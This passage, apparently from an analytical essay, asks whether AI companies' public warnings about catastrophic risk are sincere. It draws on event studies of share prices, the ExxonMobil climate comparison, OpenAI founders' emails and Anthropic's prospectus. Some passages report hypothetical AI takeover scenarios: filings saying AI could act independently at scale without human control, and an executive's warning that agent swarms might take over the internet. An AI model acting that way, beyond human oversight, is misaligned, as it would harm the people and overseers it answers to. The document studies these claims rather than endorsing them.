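Here *a* is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, and *b* measures how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the part of the share's return that the model does not predict:

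AR = R − (a + b × market return)

Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 1.2, the market falls 1 per cent on the day of a warning and the company's share price falls 6 per cent. The model predicts a fall of 1.2 per cent, so the abnormal return is −6 − (0 + 1.2 × −1) = −4.8 per cent.

Whether −4.8 per cent is unusual depends on how much the share moves on ordinary days for reasons unrelated to the market. If those movements have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the fall is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and under a normal distribution a move at least that large in either direction would happen on about 1.6 per cent of days. If the standard deviation is 4 per cent, as it might be for a young technology company, the fall is 1.2 standard deviations from zero, and a move at least that large would happen on about 23 per cent of days.

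Share prices jump more often than a normal distribution predicts, so a safer check is to rank the event day among ordinary days. If 3 of the 120 earlier days had abnormal returns at least as large as the event day's, the p-value is 4/121, or 3.3 per cent, counting the event day itself.

When investors take more than a day to react, the investigator adds up the daily abnormal returns to get a cumulative abnormal return. If the share in the example has a further abnormal return of −1.2 per cent the next day, the total is −6.0 per cent. Random movements partly cancel over time, so their standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. If it is 2 per cent for one day, it is 2.8 per cent over two days and 6.3 per cent over ten. A fall of 6.0 per cent would therefore be fairly unusual over two days but unremarkable over ten, and an investigator who chooses the window after seeing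 the prices can make the same fall look important or trivial.

MacKinlay demonstrates the method on 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies between 1989 and 1993. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97 per cent when earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5 per cent, −0.68 per cent when they fell short by more than 2.5 per cent, and indistinguishable from zero when they were close to the forecast. The researchers could use the forecasts to predict which way each share should move. A study of warnings has no such forecast, so the investigator has to write down beforehand whether she expects a warning to raise or lower the price.

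### Why a single warning proves little

MacKinlay says "tests with one event observation are not likely to be useful". With a daily standard deviation of 2 per cent, a test on a single event would detect a true abnormal return of 1 per cent only 8 per cent of the time. A test on sixteen events, the number of warnings in the calendar, would detect it about half the time. If the standard deviation were 4 per cent, the sixteen-event test would detect it only 17 per cent of the time.

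One per cent of Anthropic's value at the end of May 2026 was nearly $10 billion. A warning could therefore be worth billions to the company, and an event study would still probably fail to detect the effect.

An investigator can pool more events, but events close together are not independent. Anthropic and OpenAI both published warnings in the second week of June 2026, so their event windows overlap, and anything else that moved technology shares that week would affect both. MacKinlay handles this by combining overlapping events into one portfolio and treating it as a single observation.

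Investors may also expect the warning. If they thought there was a 70 per cent chance that a company would issue one, the share price should already include 70 per cent of its effect, and the price change on the announcement would show only the other 30 per cent. This problem is greater for Anthropic than for most companies because people expect it to issue warnings. In MacKinlay's earnings example, shares of companies with good news had already risen about 1 per cent more than market movements explained in the 20 trading days before the announcement.

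Other news on the same day can be mistaken for the effect of a warning. On 4 June 2026, the day Anthropic published its paper on self-improving AI, shares in the security company CrowdStrike fell 7 per cent. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) attributes the fall to CrowdStrike's quarterly forecasts, which disappointed the market. An investigator who looked only at the dates could wrongly conclude that the paper had frightened investors in cybersecurity.

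Share sales can distort the results in the same way. MacKinlay cites a study of 266 listed companies that announced sales of new shares between 1963 and 1981. Their average abnormal return over two days was −2.7 per cent. If Anthropic, now that it is listed, announces a share sale and a warning together, the warning may appear to lower the share price even if it attracts investors.

### Substitutes for a share price

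Before November 2026, Anthropic's valuation became public only when it raised money, every few months, so nobody could tie a change between February and May to a particular essay. Researchers therefore need substitutes for valuation, and each has serious weaknesses.

Shares in the laboratories' investors are the most obvious choice for measuring a warning's effect, but a laboratory is only a small part of what each investor owns. Anthropic's backers include Amazon and Alphabet, and OpenAI's include Amazon and Microsoft. Suppose an investor worth $3 trillion owns a tenth of a laboratory worth $965 billion, and a warning makes the laboratory 5 per cent more valuable. The investor's stake gains $4.8 billion, or 0.16 per cent of the investor's value. If the investor's daily share returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, the investigator would need nearly 700 such warnings for an 80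 per cent chance of detecting the gain.

Some cryptocurrency exchanges offered futures contracts that let people bet on the prices of Anthropic and OpenAI before either company went public. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, used them to study the release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, in July 2026. Over the days around the release, Anthropic's futures fell 1.8 per cent and OpenAI's fell 5.0 per cent, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5 per cent. If *b* were 1.2 for both futures, the predicted fall would be 1.8 per cent, so Anthropic's abnormal return would be zero and OpenAI's would be −3.2 per cent. However, this value of *b* is a guess, and Taboga warns that few people may trade these contracts and that their prices are not directly comparable with those of ordinary shares.

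Anthropic's listing solves only part of the problem, because its shares will not have 120 days of trading history until about May 2027. Until then, an investigator can set *a* to 0 and *b* to 1, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's. In the worked example this gives −5.0 per cent instead of −4.8, but the error would be larger for a share that follows the market much more strongly. MacKinlay recommends the shortcut only when there is no alternative.

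Even a full history may contain few quiet days. If Anthropic launches a model every four to six weeks, 120 trading days will contain four to six launches, each of which may move the price. These moves would raise the estimate of ordinary volatility and make the reaction to a warning look less unusual. The investigator can exclude launch days from the estimation window if she decides to do so before looking at the warnings.

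### Security shares and Claude Mythos

Share prices of companies that might lose business to the laboratories are another substitute. On 27 March 2026, investors learned that Anthropic had accidentally left draft documents about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a public database. Wallstreetcn's *AI's Next Shock* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the model a "step-change breakthrough" and that the drafts mentioned "unprecedented cybersecurity risks".

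Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell about 6 per cent that day, and a fund that holds a range of security shares fell 4.5 per cent (Nath, 2026, *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*). The S&P 500 fell about 1 per cent, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*. These numbers are close to those in the worked example. With the same assumed *b* of 1.2, the three companies had abnormal returns of about −4.8 per cent and the fund about −3.3 per cent. The fund's figure is the better guide to the whole industry because events at any one company affect it less.

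If the leak was an accident, the company did not choose its date, which removes one of the main problems in testing for strategic timing. But the drafts described both a capability and a danger, and the share prices cannot directly show which one investors were reacting to.

A warning that attackers will soon have better tools should help security companies, because customers would spend more on defence. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that the investment bank Stephens made roughly this argument on the day the shares fell. Investors sold anyway, which suggests that they saw Mythos as a competitor that could do the security companies' work. ShareCompare (2026) reported that analysts at another bank, Berenberg, thought the functions under discussion were "not new in principle".

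On 20 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that searches software for flaws. The launch triggered a fall in cybersecurity shares, with CrowdStrike losing nearly 17 per cent in four days and Okta 13 per cent, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Because shares fell on news of an ordinary product, the frightening language in the March documents may have added little to the market's reaction.

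Anthropic did not cause all of the February fall. Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* attributes part of Palo Alto's loss to weak results earlier that week. An investigator could recalculate the average without Palo Alto to see whether it changes much.

Because of the leak, measuring only the reaction to Anthropic's official announcement of Mythos on 7 April would also miss whatever investors had already learned in March. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, tracked 13 security companies through the year. By the end of March the group was down 19.8 per cent since early January, compared with 4.8 per cent for the S&P 500. At its lowest point in April it was down 25.6 per cent, a further fall of about 7 per cent from its end-of-March level, so most of the loss came before the announcement.

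The group then more than doubled from its April low and by 2 November was 64.4 per cent above its January level, while the S&P 500 was up 10.0 per cent. Privette thinks investors had misread the situation, since finding flaws is easier than getting an organisation to fix them, and AI was creating more software to protect. In June, BNN Bloomberg reported that the announcement of Mythos had increased demand for security software.

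Privette's markers for AI announcements show when share prices moved, but he does not claim that the announcements caused the movements. His index also starts with the same number of shares in each company, so expensive shares have more influence, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto alone contributed 47.4 percentage points to the gain. Even so, the recovery raises a problem for event studies, which assume that prices quickly reflect what an announcement means. If investors misjudged Mythos in April, that month's abnormal returns captured their mistake.

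The security companies' losses also don't measure Anthropic's gain. Security shares lost nearly $30 billion in value in the worst week of April. Some of that may reflect business investors expected Anthropic to win, but some may reflect lower prices for everyone or panic.

### Old news on a front page

An announcement can move a company's share price without telling investors anything new. On Friday 1 May 1998, shares in EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company, closed at about $12. That Sunday, a front-page article in the New York Times described two experimental EntreMed drugs that had destroyed tumours in mice. On Monday the shares reached $85 before closing at $51.81, a rise of 330 per cent that added $509 million to EntreMed's market value, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998).

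*Nature* had published the mouse results more than five months earlier, and newspapers, including the Times itself, had covered them. EntreMed's shares had risen 28 per cent at the time, to $15.25, but had since lost that gain. The company's finance chief, Nelson Campbell, said that the article had made more people aware of the research and that it contained no new findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. Three weeks after the article, the shares were still closing above $30, and other biotechnology companies' shares had also risen.

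The EntreMed case shows that publicity alone can be valuable, and that the benefit may outlast the excitement. Many AI warnings repeat things the companies have said for years, but a critic doesn't have to show that a warning contained new information to show that it could raise the company's value. However, EntreMed was tiny and most investors had never heard of it. One more article about Anthropic, which newspapers cover every day, would probably do much less.

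It also affects how an investigator should date warnings. A timing test uses the day the company first published the warning, but a measurement of the benefit needs the day investors noticed it, which may be months later. For EntreMed, an event study dated to the *Nature* paper would have measured a gain of 28 per cent and missed a later one nearly twelve times as large.

### What researchers have measured

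*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. These bonds have no direct connection with AI companies, so a reaction would suggest that investors had changed their view of the whole economy.

Economic theory links people's expectations about AI to a bond's yield, the annual return an investor earns by buying the bond and holding it until it is repaid. If people expect AI to make everyone much richer or to kill them, they have less reason to save, and yields should rise. If they expect AI only to make the future more uncertain, they save more as a precaution, and yields should fall.

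Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell by up to about a tenth of a percentage point around releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many dates in each year as there were releases, and measured the change in yields around them. After a correction for testing many bonds, the p-value was 3.9 per cent for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 13.2 per cent for a window of 30. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

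Taken at face value, falling yields mean that the average release made investors think an extreme outcome, whether catastrophe or abundance, was less likely. If launch-day safety reports frightened investors, yields would rise. Andrews and Farboodi give other possible explanations for the fall, including that AI enriches wealthy people who then put their savings into bonds. Their study also cannot separate the effect of a safety report's warnings from the effect of the model itself.

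Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 releases, adding many open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones. Pooling all the releases gave a change of roughly zero, so the result depended on which releases were included. A study of warnings could go wrong in the same way if it mixed statements that please investors with statements that worry them.

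Research on company shares points to a similar pattern around launches. Borri and colleagues compared shares that tend to rise when AI use rises with shares that tend to fall. In the five days around major releases by leading laboratories, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7 per cent. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9 per cent, which was only marginally significant. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses event studies to examine announcements about what AI agents can do, and describes this part of the work as exploratory.

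Taboga's comparison of two Chinese models shows that market reactions depend heavily on what investors learn from a launch. DeepSeek R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, but the market reacted mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had tried the model and analysts had studied its low costs. Nvidia, whose chips the laboratories buy, fell 17.0 per cent. Kimi K3 was much less of a bargain, and investors reacted at once. This time Nvidia fell 4.6 per cent, while the rival Chinese laboratories Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35.1 and 17.1 per cent. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent both times.

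Taboga did not subtract the market's movement or claim that the releases caused all these falls. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to an escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. A two-day window starting on DeepSeek's release date would have missed the main reaction.

Of these studies, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closest to studying warnings. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, sorted their topics into categories, and measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected news in each category. Shen then tested whether investors earned a higher return for holding the shares most sensitive to that news. If they did, the risk is "priced", meaning that investors want compensation for bearing it.

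Only the misinformation category passed this test reliably. After adjusting for other influences, the most sensitive shares earned about half a percentage point more a month than the least sensitive. But Shen read the articles behind the largest spikes and found that most were about government policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and the companies' voluntary safety commitments. The effect therefore seems to be more about policy than false information.

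The study has no usable measure for the category that includes AI safety failures and dangerous AI behaviour, because none of the main topics in the articles fitted that category well enough. It therefore does not address warnings about losing control of AI. It also measures what a newspaper printed, which may have come from companies, critics, politicians or reporters.

| Study | Event | What the researchers measured | Main result | Warnings or launches? |
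|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 model releases | US government bond yields | Yields fell | Launches |
| Björkegren | 47 model releases | US bond yields | Fell for closed models, rose for open ones | Launches |
| Borri and colleagues | Releases by leading laboratories | Shares most and least exposed to AI use | The most exposed did better | Launches |
| Taboga | Two Chinese model releases | Share indices, companies' shares and pre-listing futures | Chipmakers fell most in 2025, Chinese laboratories in 2026 | Launches |
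| Shen | Newspaper coverage of AI risk | Returns on US shares | Only the misinformation category mattered reliably | Press coverage of risks, whoever raised them |

None of these studies isolates the effect of a company's own warning. Researchers could adapt the first design by comparing releases that have similar test results but whose safety reports differ in severity on the codebook's scale. They could also study warnings made well before or after any launch, such as Altman's remarks about jobs in June 2025, but there are few of these, and launches are becoming more frequent.

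### Regulation and rivals

Event studies are least suited to testing the claim that companies warn to win favourable rules. Legislators debate a rule for months, and share prices gradually reflect its expected effect as it becomes more likely to pass. MacKinlay describes researchers who tried to solve this problem for merger laws by identifying the days on which the chance of a new law changed. Their results were largely insignificant, which could mean either that the laws had little effect on company values or that no single day brought enough news for an effect to show.

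Rivals' share prices may be more useful. Espen Eckbo tested whether companies merged to reduce competition by looking at how their competitors' shares performed. Sacks's theory predicts that when a warning makes strict regulation more likely, smaller AI laboratories should lose value relative to larger ones. But most American start-ups are not listed, and the listed Chinese laboratories are a poor substitute because an American rule could hurt them for reasons unrelated to their size.

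Comparing rivals can also show whether a warning helps the company that issues it. A general warning that AI is dangerous might make every laboratory look powerful, in which case Anthropic would face the political backlash for issuing one but share the benefit with OpenAI and Google. A warning about a named model should help mainly the company that made it. If investors reward rivals as much as the company that issues a general warning, a selfish company would do better to let somebody else issue it.

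The benefit also has to be net of the costs, such as the June export restriction that some technologists blamed on Anthropic's warnings.

### What audiences do with a warning

A warning might attract customers or distract voters without moving any share price, and experiments can test for these effects more directly. Distraction has been better tested so far. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms.

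Critics who say that fear sells sometimes mean something close to that first effect. However, AI can seem more capable of catastrophe without seeming more useful. A person who comes to believe that a chatbot could help build a weapon may think it is clever, or may decide not to use it. The headlines were about AI as a whole, so the experiments do not show whether a warning makes people prefer the company that issued it.

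The simple experiment suggested earlier, which compares a warning with a plain description, would not separate the danger from the capability. Researchers could instead write four descriptions of the same model. Two would include impressive test results, and one of each pair would also include a warning. Participants, ideally people who buy software for companies, would each read one description and say how much they would pay per month. The figures here are invented:

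| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | $20 | $21 |
| Description with test results | $26 | $27 |

In this example, the test results add $6 and the warning adds $1. Real warnings often include test results, so a researcher running the simpler experiment would find a $7 difference and attribute all of it to fear.

If the amount people would pay has a standard deviation of $15, researchers would need about 7,000 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the warning's $1 effect, but only about 200 to detect capability's $6 effect. With a few hundred participants, they could easily detect the effect of capability, miss the effect of the warning, and wrongly conclude that warnings don't affect sales.

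Researchers should ask participants separately how capable the model seems, how much they trust the company, and whether they would buy from it. A warning might make the model seem more capable but reduce trust and leave willingness to buy unchanged, or it might increase trust by making the company seem candid. Researchers could also attribute the same warning to the company, a competitor, or an independent scientist. If people discount a warning when they know the speaker sells AI, the company gains less from it than the critics suppose.

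People may not pay what they say they would, so researchers should also look at real purchases. Borri and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to more than 400 AI models. The data show how much each anonymous account spent on each model each day from January 2024 to April 2026. The average account used more than five models, and 70 per cent of accounts used at least two providers, so a customer impressed by a warning from Anthropic could switch to Claude the same day. Researchers could test whether Anthropic's share of spending rises in the week after a warning, compared with weeks when neither the company nor a competitor released a model.

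The service handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, and its customers are mostly developers and other sophisticated users, who may care more about prices and test scores than about essays on AI's risks to humanity. An executive who reads one of those essays and then signs a contract directly with Anthropic would not appear in the data.

### A benefit is not a motive

If a study overcame these difficulties and found that warnings reliably make a company more valuable, it would support one part of the accusation, that the company had something to gain. It would not show that the gain was why anyone spoke. EntreMed's value, for example, rose by $509 million in a day because of an article that a newspaper chose to print. Similarly, a doctor who warns patients about a disease may gain patients even if that was not the reason for the warning.

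If 60 per cent of warnings issued for profit raise a company's value, and 50 per cent of warnings issued for other reasons do too, a rise in value has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 as evidence of a profit motive. This is about as weak as the timing evidence in the earlier example, where a warning came near a commercial event.

Finding no benefit would not clear the companies either, because executives act on what they expect and can be wrong. A chief executive might time an essay to impress investors who turn out not to read it. Prices and experiments measure how audiences responded, but the accusation is about what the speaker intended.

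## Comparing public warnings with private statements, legal filings and costly acts

Investigators can better judge a speaker's intentions by comparing public statements with what the same people wrote in private, what they signed under threat of a lawsuit, or what they made sacrifices for. The best-known study of this kind found that ExxonMobil sounded calmer about climate change in its advertisements than in its own research. Critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of the opposite, sounding more frightened in public than they really are.

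### ExxonMobil's research and its advertisements

In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s. The company accused the journalists of picking out a few documents and invited the public to read them all. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard did so for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017).

Supran and Oreskes collected 187 ExxonMobil documents from 1977 to 2014, including 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the New York Times that read like opinion articles. They coded each document's position on whether climate change is real and caused by people, allowing for doubts that were reasonable at the time. Among the documents that took a position, 83 per cent of the papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change.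 Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, and 81 per cent expressed doubt. Another 24 documents discussed the risk that companies would have to leave some of their oil and gas in the ground, but no advertorial mentioned it. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

ExxonMobil called the study inaccurate and said that activists had paid for it. In 2020 Vijay Swarup, a vice-president of the company, published a more substantial objection in the same journal. It was based on a critique that ExxonMobil had commissioned from Kimberly Neuendorf, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis. The critique pointed out that most of the research came from Exxon and most of the advertorials from Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged in 1999. The gap between the research and the advertorials might therefore show only that the two companies held different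 views. The critique also called the coding unreliable and biased.

Supran and Oreskes replied with more documents. They reported that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger while running advertorials that questioned the science. They found that Exxon had promoted doubt too, and that the merged company continued to do so.

Anyone who copies the design for AI should expect the same objection, and should compare statements by the same company, on the same subject, from the same period. Coders could score internal messages, safety reports, filings and essays with the codebook's fields for severity and certainty. If the warnings are for show, the internal documents should score lower than the essays. Scientists working on xenotransplantation made strong claims in public without consciously lying, so a gap would be a reason for suspicion but not proof of insincerity.

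The main obstacle is access to private statements. Even the leaked drafts about Claude Mythos reveal little about what Anthropic's staff believed, because the company had apparently written them for publication. OpenAI's early emails are more useful.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its non-profit mission. His lawyers put emails between the founders into the court record, and OpenAI published others in its defence.

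On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted somebody other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A month later he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as a leading requirement.

These private messages from Altman match his February 2015 public warning about superhuman machine intelligence. The comparison is narrow, since it covers one speaker on one subject over a few months.

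The June email also contains nearly direct evidence of strategic timing. Altman and Musk had been discussing an open letter calling for AI regulation. Altman thought they should wait until the new laboratory was under way, then release the letter with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed. Altman was timing a statement about danger partly for how it would look beside the launch of his own organisation.

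He expressed the same fear in private, so the email does not suggest that the concern was false. He may have thought people would take the letter more seriously from someone building AI, which would help both the cause and the laboratory. This is one email about one planned letter, written years before OpenAI had a product to sell, but it weakens the defence that people who sincerely fear AI would never think about timing.

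Other emails show the founders treating public positions as useful. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed. The emails were about openness rather than danger, but the founders' private plan differed from their public principle.

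By 2017 OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control it. Musk wanted to run a for-profit version and hold most of its shares. In September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told him that his terms would give him a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence. They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an AI dictatorship, and that he feared Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind might create one. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether it had to do with his political goals.

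Fear and ambition are difficult to separate in these emails. If general AI is coming and the wrong person might control it, each founder has a reason to want control himself. Because a founder could make this argument whether or not he sincerely held the fear, it is a poor test of sincerity, and there is good reason to watch what people gain by making it.

The emails are limited evidence. Both sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to release, and each wanted to win. Musk and Sutskever have since left OpenAI, so the emails describe a different group of people from the one that published the company's plan in June 2026. No comparable collection exists for Anthropic, the company critics accuse most often.

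### What a prospectus can prove

Lawyers and regulators read some statements more strictly than others. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred leading AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law covers exaggerating the risk as well as understating it, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, very little for companies of this size.

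A prospectus carries much greater liability, which falls more heavily on understating risks than on overstating them. Investors can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. A company that lists a danger that never arrives has little to fear, because hardly anyone loses money from being warned too much. A detailed warning can also help the company in court by making it harder for investors to argue that its hopeful forecasts misled them.

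In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how Anthropic's and OpenAI's lawyers would handle a risk factor as strange as the end of civilisation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

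Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. The section's length is weak evidence that Anthropic fears AI, since it also covers ordinary business risks such as keeping staff and dealing with regulators.

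Suppose 98 per cent of companies that sincerely feared a catastrophe would warn of it in the prospectus, and so would 90 per cent of companies that did not fear one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and finding the warning would raise the probability that the company is sincere from 50 to 52 per cent. These figures are invented, but a careful lawyer would want the warning in the document whatever the executives believed. Once an executive has said in public that AI might kill everyone, leaving it out would itself be a risk.

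The tone of the filing's passages on AI risk may be more informative than their presence. In his close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as a routine problem. He thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also says its central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed.

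If frightening people attracted investors, a company would have little reason to tone down its warnings in a prospectus. Mowshowitz's reading therefore counts against the simplest form of investor appeal, but it leaves room for a subtler one, in which companies tell investors mostly about the power of self-improving AI and the public mostly about its dangers. Coders could test this by scoring both sets of statements for capability claims as well as severity.

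Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also tells investors that the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It says that the founders' company will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Investors who later complain that safety cost them money will find it hard to claim they were not warned.

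### Six statements about one subject

Anthropic's statements about AI speeding up its own research are a better test than its general warnings, because several documents from a period of about three months address the same subject. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for this in the company's safety policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the normal rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so one that came only from hiring more people or buying more computers would not count.

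| Date in 2026 | Document | Main readers | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Everyone | Research was faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of that report | METR, an outside evaluator | The central estimate was just below 2, and exceeding 2 seemed plausible |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Investors | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
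| 2 November | First amendment | Investors | It had failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Customers and researchers | This model had probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Investors | The company had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the safety report is about one model, whereas the company based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

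METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the public and private versions of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and found that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, and METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

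The company had a figure within 2 per cent of an alarming round number, and a formal report in which to publish it, but it chose the calmer wording. A company that simply exaggerated danger would not have done so. As with ExxonMobil, the public statements were less alarming than the private ones, but the gap here is much smaller and concerns how to describe an uncertain estimate, not whether the problem exists.

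Understatement can also be strategic. When Anthropic crossed its own threshold, its policy required extra work, including recording important AI development activity and checking its models more thoroughly for dangerous behaviour. Governments might also have started asking questions two months before the company filed to sell shares. Its researchers may instead have been honestly cautious, since Brinsa reports that they thought their central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

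The November amendment may have had a legal motive. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, so a company close to its threshold has good reason to update its prospectus quickly. That would explain both the timing of the change and its appearance in the prospectus. A critic could still see the amendment as an advertisement, since it told investors nine days before trading began that AI was about to double the company's rate of progress. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, which is odd for an advertisement.

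Outsiders can't judge whether the determination was justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes forecasts for future models, the company's stated basis for saying it met the threshold.

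Amodei's statements were more alarming than any of these documents. Ortutay reports that in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The August report came from the same company, and the prospectus passages that journalists quoted contain no equivalent warning. Either Amodei exaggerates when no lawyer is checking, or the lawyers and report writers tone down what he believes. Internal messages from September would help settle this by showing whether his colleagues discussed the swarm as a real possibility.

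### What the companies and their staff gave up

Outsiders can infer sincerity from an act only if an insincere company would lose more by it than a sincere one would. Few of the companies' best-known sacrifices clearly meet that condition.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026. The restriction reduced its sales but also became an enormous news story. An earlier decision is better evidence because hardly anyone knew about it at the time, so Anthropic could not have gained publicity from it. In *Inside Anthropic* (2024), the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo reported that the company had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. However, the reasons for the delay come from Anthropic's own account,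 and a small company might have hesitated to launch for other reasons.

Individuals have sometimes made clearer sacrifices than companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take them. His willingness to lose the shares is strong evidence of what he believed, but not direct evidence of Altman's beliefs.

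Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is more useful for judging the company, because he described his former colleagues' beliefs while attacking their conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and quoted his remarks on both. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, by his account, know how serious the danger is but keep racing to build the technology before anyone else, because they think no rival would be as responsible. As a critic of Anthropic, he had no reason to flatter it on this point. His account supports the view that the company's warnings are sincere, but also that sincerity has not slowed it down.

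In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson defended the company by pointing to its testing for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy. A commentary in The State of AI argued that no bank selling a company's shares would want its staff predicting disaster just before meetings with investors, and that companies normally spend money to suppress such talk. It also concedes that a personal estimate of the chance of extinction is not a measurement. The commentary makes a good case that Anthropic did not plan the September warnings, but a weak case that it did not plan its earlier, more polished essays.

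Critics' best example of a warning that backfired is the June 2026 export restriction. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that it let the company restore them on 1 July. Some technologists blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the ban. If they were right, the warnings cost the company nearly three weeks of sales of those models.

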